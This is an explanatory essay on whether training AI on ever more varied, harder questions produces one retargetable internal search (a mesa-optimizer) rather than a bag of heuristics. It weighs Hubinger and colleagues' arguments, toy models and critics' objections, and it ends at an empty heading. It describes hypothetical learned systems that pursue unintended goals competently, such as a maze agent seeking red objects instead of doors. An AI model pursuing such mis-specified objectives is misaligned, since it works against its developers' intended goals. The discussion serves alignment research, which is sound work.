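# Does training on ever-harder questions select for unified search?

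## What does the argument claim?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. According to a long-running argument in the field, as a system's training questions become more varied and difficult, it will come to rely on unified search rather than an ever larger collection of narrow rules. Unified search is a single general procedure that can find solutions for almost any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presented an influential early version of the argument and largely discussed reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Later writers applied the reasoning to language models.

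Suppose a model answers only questions about how to drive from one town to another. It could store a rule for each familiar trip, so that a question about Leeds and York triggers the answer "take the A64". Or it could store a map and a procedure that works out a route between any two points. Both designs give the same answers on familiar trips, but they behave differently on trips that never came up in training. They also differ in size. A country with 1,000 towns has 999,000 ordered pairs of start and destination. The number of stored rules grows with the number of pairs, while the map grows only with the roads and the procedure stays the same length.

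A stored rule of this kind is a heuristic, meaning a learned rule that gives a useful output for a limited class of inputs without comparing alternatives. A heuristic can cover more than one trip ("if both towns lie on the coast, follow the coast road"). A model can also have thousands of heuristics and add up their outputs or choose among them. Researchers often call such a collection a "bag of heuristics".

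Nobody decides which of these designs a neural network ends up with. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. It shapes the network's internal workings only through the answers they produce. Gradient descent is itself a search through possible settings of the weights, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. The dispute is about whether the network it produces also searches.

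A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through a fixed stack of layers. A pass can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the previous one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on that number for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 sequential elementary operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Redwood Research, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), found that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers across models with public weights, and has grown slowly in recent years.

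A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the chain of dependent steps can grow with the text. A model might therefore search within one forward pass, across several pages of written reasoning, or not at all. Search in the written text is weak evidence of what a single pass can do.

### Two meanings of "search"

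On a broad definition, general-purpose search is any process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process can have any inner workings as long as its plans work, and it does not have to solve every possible problem, which no practical procedure could. It does have to be retargetable, meaning that it pursues a different goal when given one as input, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that a procedure that handles many problems cannot have its target built in, so it must receive the target as an input.

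On a narrower definition, a process is a search only if it evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. This is close to what Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) calls selection. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on its quality and try again, whereas a controller, such as a missile's guidance system, follows only one path and has to make it a good one. Hubinger and colleagues also have selection in mind when they define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective, but they add the requirement that the system itself explicitly represent that objective. They call a trained network that fits this description a mesa-optimizer because it is one level below the training process that produced it ("mesa" means "below" and is the counterpart of "meta"). A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because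 although a designer chose its shape to keep water in, the cap runs no search of its own.

The choice of definition changes what counts as evidence. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is a search on both definitions. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the smallest sum of length so far and straight-line distance to the destination, until it reaches the destination. The destination is a pair of coordinates, so anyone can retarget A* by changing them. Yet A* never lists complete routes and compares them. If a network ran A*, an investigator who looked inside it for complete candidate routes would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the network was not searching. Learned searches could be harder still to recognise. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a chess player who looks for threats that any good plan must deal with. The candidates here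 are threats, so an investigator who looked only for moves would miss them.

A thermostat raises the opposite problem. Demski treats it as a controller, since it switches the heating on or off by a rule, comparing the measured temperature with the set one, and weighs up no alternatives. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a follow-up to the Conjecture essay, adds that one could even describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". Turning the dial gives the thermostat a new target without changing anything else, so it is retargetable, and it falls short of the broad definition only because its class of goals is so small. A network that can be given new goals therefore does not necessarily compare candidates. Setting unfamiliar goals and checking the plans can provide evidence of search under the broad definition, but the narrow definition requires looking inside the network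 for alternatives and their scores, because a good enough rule could produce the same plans.

There may be no sharp line between heuristics and search. *Searching for Searching for Search* describes a continuum, because real searches consider only some of the options and often score them by rules of thumb, and a network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search, using a series of heuristics. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes further and treats any search or planning inside a network as implemented by heuristics. One version of the spectrum view predicts that as a model meets more varied data, its old rules apply less well and it uses search for more of its work, until at some point it may use search for everything. Unified search would then be the far end of a scale. Finding one search-like circuit (a subset of a network's components that together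 carry out an identifiable computation) would show that a network had moved away from the heuristic end, but not how far.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. To do well on questions that are both varied and hard, a system needs methods that carry over to questions it has never met.
2. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find compact ones, meaning those with a short description.
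3. The most compact solution that is general enough is a search, because a way of finding answers takes less room than the answers.
4. The search is single and retargetable: the network uses one procedure for most of its tasks and supplies it with a different goal each time.

Hubinger and colleagues argue for the first three steps. Their standard examples are chess, Go and shogi, which have a vast number of positions, but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, plays well from all of them. They also offer a toy model in which internal search becomes more useful as environments grow more diverse. The case for retargetability rests largely on the way searches break problems up. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle divides into a route to Sacramento and a route onward, and each part is a route-finding problem with its own destination. A procedure that accepts any destination can handle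 both the parts and the whole. *Searching for Search* therefore argues that retargetability could be useful even in a system that only ever has one final target.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Generality may be unnecessary. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A modest number of rules may also be enough to answer a million questions if the questions share enough regularities. Gradient descent may not favour compactness, particularly since search uses computation on every question, and a network with a fixed compute budget could use that computation for better rules.

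The step from "compact and general" to "search" has a clear counterexample in ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear relationship between inputs *X* and outputs *y* while keeping the coefficients small. One formula gives the best coefficients *w* for any data set of this kind:

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method penalises large coefficients. The formula is short and general, but it compares no candidates, so it would count as search only on a very loose reading of the broad definition. A network that had learned to apply it to examples in its input would generalise well to new data sets without searching.

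Even a network that does search might use separate searches for routes and for chess, with no parts in common, or a search whose goal is always the same. *Searching for Searching for Search* also raises the possibility that many procedures that deserve to be called search have no consistent objective. In that case, there would be no goal to find or replace.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. The steps also need different evidence. Good performance on unfamiliar questions supports the claim that a network has learned something general, but it does not establish that the network has learned a search, or that it uses only one.

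### Difficulty and diversity

"Harder questions" can mean more difficult questions or a more diverse set of them. Difficulty here is the number of dependent steps a question takes. A route through forty junctions, where each turn depends on where the last one led, is more difficult than a route through four. Diversity is the number of kinds of question, such as routes, sums, translations and chess problems. A training set can increase in one without increasing in the other. For example, ten thousand olympiad geometry problems are very difficult but similar in kind, while a general-knowledge quiz covers a wide range but takes only one act of recall per question.

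Hubinger and colleagues consider training data that is difficult but has no diversity, because it consists of one very long maze. If the way through passes 10,000 two-way junctions, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, while a simple program that solves any maze can fit in a few hundred bytes. A training method with a strong enough bias toward short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one. The example depends on that bias, because the list of turns solves the training maze just as well.

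Diversity supports the argument more directly, but only when the varied questions have something in common. The same authors say the pressure towards compact solutions is greatest where details differ widely but the high-level features stay the same, as in chess. A classifier that has to learn random labels has plenty of variety in its data but gains almost nothing from compression. The authors also concede that the number of "different" situations depends on the level at which one divides up an environment, so any claim that one training set is more diverse than another needs a stated way of counting.

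Difficulty also affects where a search could take place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues equate hard tasks with those that benefit from a lot of serial computation. They cite a complexity theory result implying that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. Past some point, making questions harder should therefore push any search into the written reasoning, while adding more kinds of easy question would not.

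### Why the conclusion matters

If the argument is right, a system built only to answer questions would contain a planner that accepts goals as input, and a good record on the training questions would not guarantee that the planner receives the goals its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues call one side of this problem unintended optimization, in which a system may run a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended and may take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. The objective can also be wrong. In another of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training equally well. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the wrong things.

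Retargetability also appeals to safety researchers because a retargetable search has a place where its goal enters, which a bag of heuristics lacks. If they could locate the search and that place inside a network, they might be able to read the goal or, as *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests, replace it while keeping the system's abilities intact.

A system that does no search could still be unsafe. Demski argues that a controller can push powerfully towards an outcome without comparing options internally, and that this might also produce severe misalignment, though not through a treacherous plan that the system had explicitly worked out.

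## Why might no stock of heuristics be large enough for varied questions?

The argument starts with coverage, the share of possible questions that a given set of rules or procedures can answer. Hubinger and colleagues used a small mathematical model to study the choice between stored rules and search. In the model, training splits a fixed budget between tuning rules in advance and building a search that runs later.

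### The toy model

The model measures "optimization power" in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so ten bits narrow the set to one policy in 1,024. The unit is an awkward fit for gradient descent, which never halves a set of options. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the paper's chapter on this subject, one reader asked how many halvings a training run performs. Another suggested taking the share of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and counting the halvings needed to reach that share.

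Suppose training supplies *P* bits in total and has to prepare a network for *N* task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training can build a learner that does *x* bits of search of its own at run time, and building it costs *f*(*x*) bits. The other *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning, and the *N* instances have to share them. The search needs no sharing, because it runs afresh on whichever instance turns up and contributes its full *x* bits each time. Each instance therefore receives

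*B*(*x*) = (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, with *f*(*x*) no larger than *P*. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training ends up at the value of *x* that makes this total largest.

An extra bit of search takes *f*′(*x*) bits away from tuning, or *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits from each instance. The slope of *B* is therefore 1 − *f*′(*x*)/*N*, which is zero where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. That point is a maximum as long as each extra bit of search takes more bits from tuning than the one before. More search is worthwhile until the next bit would take as many bits from tuning as there are instances that will use it.

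The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be 10*x*². Then *f*′(*x*) is 20*x* and the best *x* is *N*/20, until the search takes up the whole budget at *x* = 10.

| Instances (*N*) | Search per instance (*x*) | Cost of building the search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 999.975 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
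| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With one instance, almost all the effort goes into tuning. With 100, search supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits that each instance receives, and with 200, all the bits come from search. Beyond 200, a searching network still gets 10 bits per instance, while the return to pure tuning keeps shrinking towards zero.

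The best *x* depends on *N* but not on *P*, unless the search has used up the budget. If training runs twice as long on the same 100 instances, raising *P* to 2,000, *x* stays at 5. All the extra effort goes into tuning, and the total per instance rises from 12.5 bits to 22.5. In this model, a wider range of questions produces more search, but more training on the same questions does not. Hubinger and colleagues concluded from the link with diversity that developers who want to avoid mesa-optimizers could build many separate systems, each for a restricted set of tasks.

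The formula leaves out the computation that search requires. The paper does note that *x* must have a maximum because a learner has limited computing power, and a language model's limit within one forward pass is tight. If the maximum were 2 bits, each of 200 instances would receive 6.8 bits instead of 10. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that search uses resources that a better policy could have used, and concludes that the best program with fixed resources may be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

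### When questions share a policy

The result assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Suppose instead that 1,000 instances fall into 10 groups, and one policy works for everything in a group. Training then has only 10 policies to tune, so the effective *N* is 10. The best *x* falls from 10 to 0.5, and tuning supplies more than 99 percent of the total. Because instances share policies, each now gets about 100 bits from tuning, ten times what the entire budget could provide through search.

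A thousand questions can therefore favour either design, depending on how much they have in common. A comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made this point using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, which was to predict the next token, or piece of text. The commenter suggested that when tasks overlap like this, adding more of them raises the return to training effort, because every improvement to the shared policy helps with all of them. The toy model predicts the opposite. The example's weakness is that "predict the next token" describes what GPT-2 did but not how it did it. A network could carry out that policy with thousands of rules or with a search.

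Sharing also affects how hard it is to build a search. The model treats the effort required as independent of *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. One commenter called this plainly false. A search that ignored what training had already learned would repeat the work, the commenter argued, so training has to build that knowledge into the search, and the knowledge differs between environments. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops and very hard in general. One author agreed that the effort varies, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to supply.

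Another comment in the thread pointed out that search generalises well only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. DeepMind gave AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi, the rules of each game, so it could simulate any move exactly. A network that has to learn the rules of a hundred different domains needs a hundred bodies of knowledge whether or not it searches. Similarly, the route-planner from the towns example cannot use its procedure in a country for which it has no map.

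One partial answer is that a search can generate some of its own heuristics. johnswentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), a LessWrong essay, describes a method called problem relaxation. The searcher ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line shows which openings to try first. Someone planning a shopping trip can look for a free hour before choosing a shop. The essay adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with planning a route between nearly any two towns. Vendrov replied that methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for expecting searches similar to A*, and that the essay had moved his view substantially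 in that direction. A searcher must still know what the constraints are before it can ignore any, so relaxation reduces the number of heuristics it must store but does not replace its knowledge of the domain.

### Combining heuristics

Questions with different answers may not need different heuristics. A network with 50 heuristics that applies three to each question has 19,600 possible combinations (50 × 49 × 48 / 6). Doubling the stock to 100 raises the number to 161,700. A stock that grows slowly could therefore keep up with a range of questions that grows much faster.

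For example, translating a sentence may require one rule about word order, one about tense and one about polite forms of address. Training can improve each rule on every sentence where it applies, even if no training sentence requires all three. In the toy model, the number of things to tune would then be closer to 50 than to 19,600. With *N* at 50, the best *x* is 2.5 and search supplies only 2.5 of the 21.25 bits per instance.

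19,600 is an upper limit on coverage, because many combinations will give nonsense or duplicate each other, and some questions will need a rule that the stock lacks. Combining rules also works only where the questions have regularities that rules can capture. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* invented a game that has none. The one-player version starts from a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an "A" or a "B" to the end, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string that is easy to compute but has no known pattern. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. Nothing about the current string indicates which letter to add, so the player has to compute ahead and compare the outcomes. The start must be random because a fixed start allows only 1,024 possible games, and a table could hold the winning moves.

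The game was a reply to another commenter, who had claimed that "just heuristics" are enough for any level of performance. That commenter then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but admitted to having no definition of them. The commenter expected that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well using a very large bundle of heuristics. One author replied, from memory, that AlphaZero without its tree search plays at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman, and suspected that the network was already doing some search internally. Strong play could not settle the disagreement, because either heuristics or internal search could explain it.

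### When does choosing the rules become a search?

Something still has to determine which three of the 50 heuristics apply to a question. Each heuristic might have its own trigger, so that the tense rule fires whenever the sentence contains a past-tense verb. Selection then takes little computation and doesn't require comparing heuristics. But if no feature of a question indicates the right three, triggers are useless, and a selector that relied on memory would need a separate entry for each of the 19,600 combinations, which would eliminate the saving that combining heuristics was supposed to bring.

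A selector could also try out combinations of rules and keep the best. Scoring all 19,600 trios would take a lot of computation, but the selector could instead pick the best single rule, then the best partner for it, then the best third, which takes 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 evaluations. This might miss the best trio, but it would still be a search on the narrow definition, because it evaluates candidates and returns the best one it finds, even though all the candidates are heuristics.

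A selector that considers only one option but can reject it falls between triggers and trials. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on johnswentworth's essay, proposes reserving the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals in some way. He counts applying the ordinary least squares formula for a best-fitting line as a powerful heuristic, not as search. A solver who recalls the formula, checks that it suits the problem and then applies it has deliberated, even if the first proposal was the only one, because the check could have failed (for example, if the problem had too many dimensions). On this view, an investigator should ask what happens inside the network when the usual rule fits badly, and whether some internal estimate of the rule's quality changes the choice.

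*Malign generalization without internal search*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical agent built around a switch statement, a programming construct that runs different code for each of several cases. The agent observes the world, matches it to one of its listed states, and carries out the actions stored for that state. In the post's example, an agent learns to land a spacecraft in a simulation where the landing pad is always red. Its rules set how hard to fire each thruster according to whether red ground lies to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the craft will fly competently into the crater. This is the same kind of failure as the maze agent that sought red objects instead of doors, but the lander never compares options.

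The post then lets the agent call much more capable subroutines, such as ones that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. Some of these may run powerful searches. Evan Hubinger, the first-listed author of the 2019 paper, objected that this is just optimization with a switch statement setting the objective. The post's author replied with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can write a single objective that covers both branches, but it explains no more than the instructions do.

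The two sides disagree over the word "objective" but accept the same structure, which matters more for unified search. An agent that switches between separate searches for theorems and routes is general and does search, but no single procedure handles most of its tasks. *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a similar mixture, in which a system picks its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. The toy model doesn't rule out such mixtures. Its *x* is the amount of search applied to each instance, and *f*(*x*) is small per instance when *N* is large only if the same search serves all the instances, which is part of what the argument was meant to show.

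A switch also needs cases that it can tell apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, as developers of language models commonly do. It distinguishes generalists from "conditional policies", which behave differently in different settings, and links the outcome to how distinguishable the training environments are and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. Chess problems and requests for jokes look nothing alike, so a network could easily send them to different procedures. Such obvious variety may favour a single search less than variety among questions that look alike.

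### Questions that never came up before

So far the *N* instances have been a fixed list, so training could in principle prepare for each one. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, argues that agents often face new situations for which they could not have memorised a correct or even nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, he writes, this creates a "direct pressure" towards generality, in addition to any preference for compact programs. The pressure is greater still where selection favours success in entirely new environments, which Ruthenis suspects is how human intelligence arose. johnswentworth agreed that this was an important point and that his essay had left it out.

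Ruthenis sees something similar in machine learning when developers do not repeat training examples. If every question appears only once, storing its exact answer never lowers the error on a later question, so only what carries over to new questions helps. In the toy model, this corresponds to letting *N* grow without limit, so the tuning term goes to zero and only *x* is left.

But a new question may be of a familiar kind. A driver who has never travelled between two particular coastal towns can still follow the coast road. New questions of this kind don't favour search over a rule that also works on unseen cases. The new questions also have to appear during training, because those that arise after release don't change the weights unless developers use them in further training.

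Evolution is the usual example of this pressure. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that plants' policies had to be simple because evolution was optimising them for so many circumstances, while animals with nervous systems can work out responses for themselves. A commenter on *Malign generalization without internal search* asked why humans evolved to search over actions at all if bundles of heuristics would have done equally well. This is some evidence that search can outperform heuristics in a varied world, but it is a single case, and Hubinger and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that their comparison with evolution would not survive close scrutiny.

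### Amortised and direct optimization

The two terms of the toy model correspond to a distinction from statistics, which Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* applies to AI. Direct optimization works out an answer to each problem when the problem arrives. Given a question *q* and a way of scoring answers *S*, it looks for

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of *S*(*q*, *a*),

the answer with the highest score. A chess program that explores a tree of possible moves from the current position works like this. Amortised optimization instead starts with a collection of problems and good solutions, and fits a function that maps one to the other:

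*φ*\* = argmin over *φ* of the sum over *i* of error(*g*_φ(*q*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ).

Here *g*_φ is the function, *φ* stands for its adjustable numbers, and *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the training questions and their solutions. A new question then needs only one evaluation of *g*. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, and it fits because the large effort of collecting solutions and fitting the function is spread over every later use. In the toy model, (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* is the amortised part and *x* is the direct part.

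A direct optimizer with the rules of chess and enough computing time can find strong moves in positions unlike any that came before. An amortised player would have to see millions of games, and how well it plays in an unfamiliar position depends on how well its learned function generalizes beyond those games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best answer, while the amortised one reaches the best guess its training data supports. However, direct optimization does badly when each step offers a huge number of options, chance plays a large part, or the agent cannot see the full state of the world. Many of the varied questions people ask language models have at least one of these features, so more variety does not always favour search.

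In practice engineers combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one learned function suggested promising moves for the tree search to start from, and another estimated the value of positions so that the search could stop early. According to Conjecture's post, people seem to do something similar, giving amortised responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when it is hard and novel. The post tentatively predicts that advanced AI will also be a mixture, with a larger amortised part because that part takes much less compute to run.

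Even if a network's training is "amortised", the network may solve some problems directly, because that may be the best way for *g* to produce the right answer. In that case, *g* would contain a direct optimizer that nobody designed. According to the post, a powerful direct optimizer is difficult to fit into a single forward pass, partly because tree search needs branching as well as repeated steps, but there is more room for one in written reasoning. The post describes prompting a language model to reason step by step as a way to elicit a very basic form of direct optimization.

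## Is one search procedure more compact than many heuristics?

A search procedure might take up less room in the network than many heuristics, even where the heuristics could answer every training question. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, and they expect this compression to matter most where good performance needs a very complex policy.

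Much of the saving comes from reading information in the question instead of storing it. In the 2019 paper's example of a single long maze, a 300-byte solver takes 2,400 bits. Each turn at a two-way junction takes one bit, so the solver is shorter than a list of turns once the route passes more than 2,400 such junctions. A full map of the maze would take more bits than the list, but the solver reads the map at run time, so the map doesn't add to the solver's length. A network that had to store both the map and the solver would use fewer bits by storing the turns instead.

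### A break-even count

The same comparison works for many tasks at once. Suppose a search procedure takes *S* bits to write down and each task's goal takes another *g* bits, while a heuristic that handles one task takes *h* bits. For *N* tasks, the heuristics need *N* × *h* bits and the search needs *S* + *N* × *g*. The search is shorter when

*N* > *S*/(*h* − *g*).

With the illustrative values *S* = 20,000, *h* = 200 and *g* = 20, the two designs break even at about 111 tasks.

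| Tasks | Heuristics (bits) | Search (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,200 |
| 111 | 22,200 | 22,220 |
| 112 | 22,400 | 22,240 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 220,000 |

The break-even point depends heavily on *g*. If each question states its goal in full, as a request for a route does, *g* is close to zero and the break-even point falls to 100 tasks. But some goals are hard to state. A description of what makes a joke funny could take almost as many bits as a rule for telling one. If *g* is 190, the break-even point rises to more than 2,000 tasks.

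The break-even point also rises when tasks share heuristics. If each heuristic serves five tasks, the heuristics take 40 bits per task, and the break-even point rises from 111 tasks to 1,000. If each serves ten, they take 20 bits per task, the same as stating a goal, so the search never becomes shorter. This assumes that tasks sharing a heuristic still have separate goals. If they also share a goal, the search states only one goal per group and becomes shorter after about 111 groups of ten, or 1,110 tasks.

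Search is less likely to be more compact than heuristics that can be combined. At 200 bits each, the 50 heuristics from the earlier example take 10,000 bits, half the length of the search procedure alone, and if each has its own trigger, the network stores nothing more for each combination. For 1,000 tasks the search takes 40,000 bits, the same as 200 heuristics, so search is more compact only if those tasks need more than 200 different rules. The comparison therefore depends on how many new rules each additional task requires, as well as on the number of tasks.

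Compactness might matter even if the training method doesn't favour short programs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's size limits the complexity of what it can represent, so training for performance alone will tend to fit as much as possible into the available space. In the example, a network with room for 50,000 bits can hold heuristics for 250 tasks, or the search procedure and 1,500 goals. With room for only 21,000 bits, it can hold heuristics for 105 tasks, or the search procedure and 50 goals. A tight limit can therefore favour heuristics if the search procedure leaves too little space for goals. Whether gradient descent favours short programs when the network has room to spare is a separate question.

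### One routine that calls itself

The count so far treats each task as a single problem. But a search can call itself on parts of a problem, as with the route from Los Angeles to Seattle, and johnswentworth argues that this makes a retargetable routine (one that accepts any goal) more compact. If a plan has 20 intermediate goals, a separate 20,000-bit search for each would take 400,000 bits, while a single retargetable routine would take 20,000 bits plus 400 to specify the goals.

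Vendrov replied that this structure favours search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, normally have different weights in each layer. A routine stored in layer 10 cannot run again in layer 20 of the same forward pass unless training has also put a copy there. If a search had to call itself five times within a pass and needed a full copy each time, *S* would rise to 100,000 bits and the break-even point to about 556 tasks.

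The domain knowledge that a search relies on also takes up space. If the tasks fall into ten domains, and each domain requires 5,000 bits of facts and guiding heuristics, the fixed storage is 70,000 bits and the break-even point is about 389 tasks. The search still takes less space once there are enough tasks, because its domain knowledge grows with the number of domains, not the number of goals. If every goal needed its own guiding heuristics, the search would have to store something for each task, as the bag of heuristics does, and would lose most of its advantage.

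This is why it matters whether heuristics depend mostly on the environment, as johnswentworth claims. The essay gives two reasons. First, an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and a person's limited time and money, and the same few tend to be the bottleneck whatever the person wants. Someone with a crowded calendar benefits from choosing a time slot first when planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout, but someone with free days would benefit much less. Second, distant parts of the world mostly affect one another through a few summary features, so a method for influencing those features serves many goals.

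Problem relaxation could reduce the storage further. Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. A solver must first divide a problem into sensible constraints before it can decide which to ignore, and storing that ability also takes bits. Relaxation is therefore a good reason to expect fewer stored heuristics, but we can't infer from it how many would remain.

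Searchers can also store answers to subproblems that recur. johnswentworth treats this as a way to speed up a search without steering it. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, counts it as one more heuristic, since both relaxation and stored answers replace a hard problem with a related one that is easier to solve. Stored answers make the program faster but longer, so a method that selects only for short programs would disfavor them.

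### The cost of running a search

Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that description length is the wrong measure for a neural network because it ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items, and about 2.4 billion billion to sort twenty.

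Vendrov suspects that people expect search partly because human programmers like short programs, which are easy to write and check, and a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed in advance, which Vendrov sketches as "at most 50 serial steps", each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. (The limits of several thousand operations quoted earlier for Gemma 3 count much smaller steps.) The network runs no faster if it leaves part of this computation unused, so any operation it uses to compare options could have gone toward a better rule.

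A simple search uses up such a budget quickly. If each position offers *b* options and the search looks *d* moves ahead, the last level alone contains *b*^*d* positions. If *b* = 30 and scoring a position takes 1,000 multiplications and additions, the network can score 100,000 positions per step. It could then score the 27,000 positions three moves ahead in one step and the 810,000 positions four moves ahead in nine steps. The 24.3 million positions five moves ahead would take 243 steps, but only 50 are available. Memory is even more limited, since holding all 27,000 positions at once leaves less than four bytes for each. A search that follows one branch at a time needs less memory but more sequential steps.

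Good heuristics greatly reduce these numbers. If learned rules discard all but three of the 30 options at each point, a search nine moves deep ends with 19,683 positions, fewer than the full search has after three moves. Splitting a problem also helps. A plan with six choices of ten options each has a million versions, but if it splits into two independent halves of three choices each, a planner needs to examine only 2,000. In reply to Lang, johnswentworth wrote that trying out options works well on small problems but very badly on problems with many dimensions, and that most of the work in a good search is reducing high-dimensional problems to small ones.

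Vendrov and his critics also disagreed about what to call a search that relies on such methods. Vendrov estimated that A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while a person may evaluate a few dozen and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy. He would call the person's reasoning "not very search-like". A commenter on his post replied that the argument for mesa-optimizers is about general problem solving, however few candidates the solver evaluates. If search is defined that broadly, Vendrov's objection rules out only crude searches. His conclusion would largely stand under his own narrower definition, because a network that mostly applied good heuristics and checked a handful of options would be close to the non-search end of the scale.

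### Where Vendrov expects exceptions

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* concedes that search may outperform heuristics in domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. A rule for good turns in one random maze is useless in the next, so the network loses little by spending its computation on search, and even a mild preference for simplicity could then make training favor search. Most questions people ask a language model have many more regularities than a random maze, so this exception gives limited support to the claim about varied questions.

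Vendrov's other exception is evolution. Evolution selects for short descriptions because genes have to specify a brain in much less space than a full list of its connections would take, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues drew the same contrast in 2019. They called the genome an "information funnel" and suggested that a similar funnel could appear in systems that learn to design network architectures. Vendrov adds that one could also appear if training were spread over so many machines that communication between them became a bottleneck. The human brain is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it first seems, because the pressure that may have produced its capacity for search is largely missing from current training.

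One commenter thought Vendrov put too much weight on the genome, and argued that search is central to what humans can do. Vendrov answered that humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge. He also cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, which plays extremely well and, he thought, very likely doesn't compare many possible actions before choosing one. AlphaZero with its tree search, by contrast, considers tens of thousands of positions per move. AlphaStar shows that a program can play a complicated game well without an external tree search. But Vendrov was guessing about what happens inside AlphaStar's network, and he admitted he was more confused about AlphaZero's network when it plays without tree search, because DeepMind trained that network to imitate the results of tree search.

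Hubinger and colleagues raised the main objection in their 2019 paper. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers but a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because when the network has to run fast, training will build in useful heuristics ahead of time. They also noted that developers use far more computation to train a typical model than to run it once, which favours doing most of the optimization during training.

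### The same trade-off in route planners

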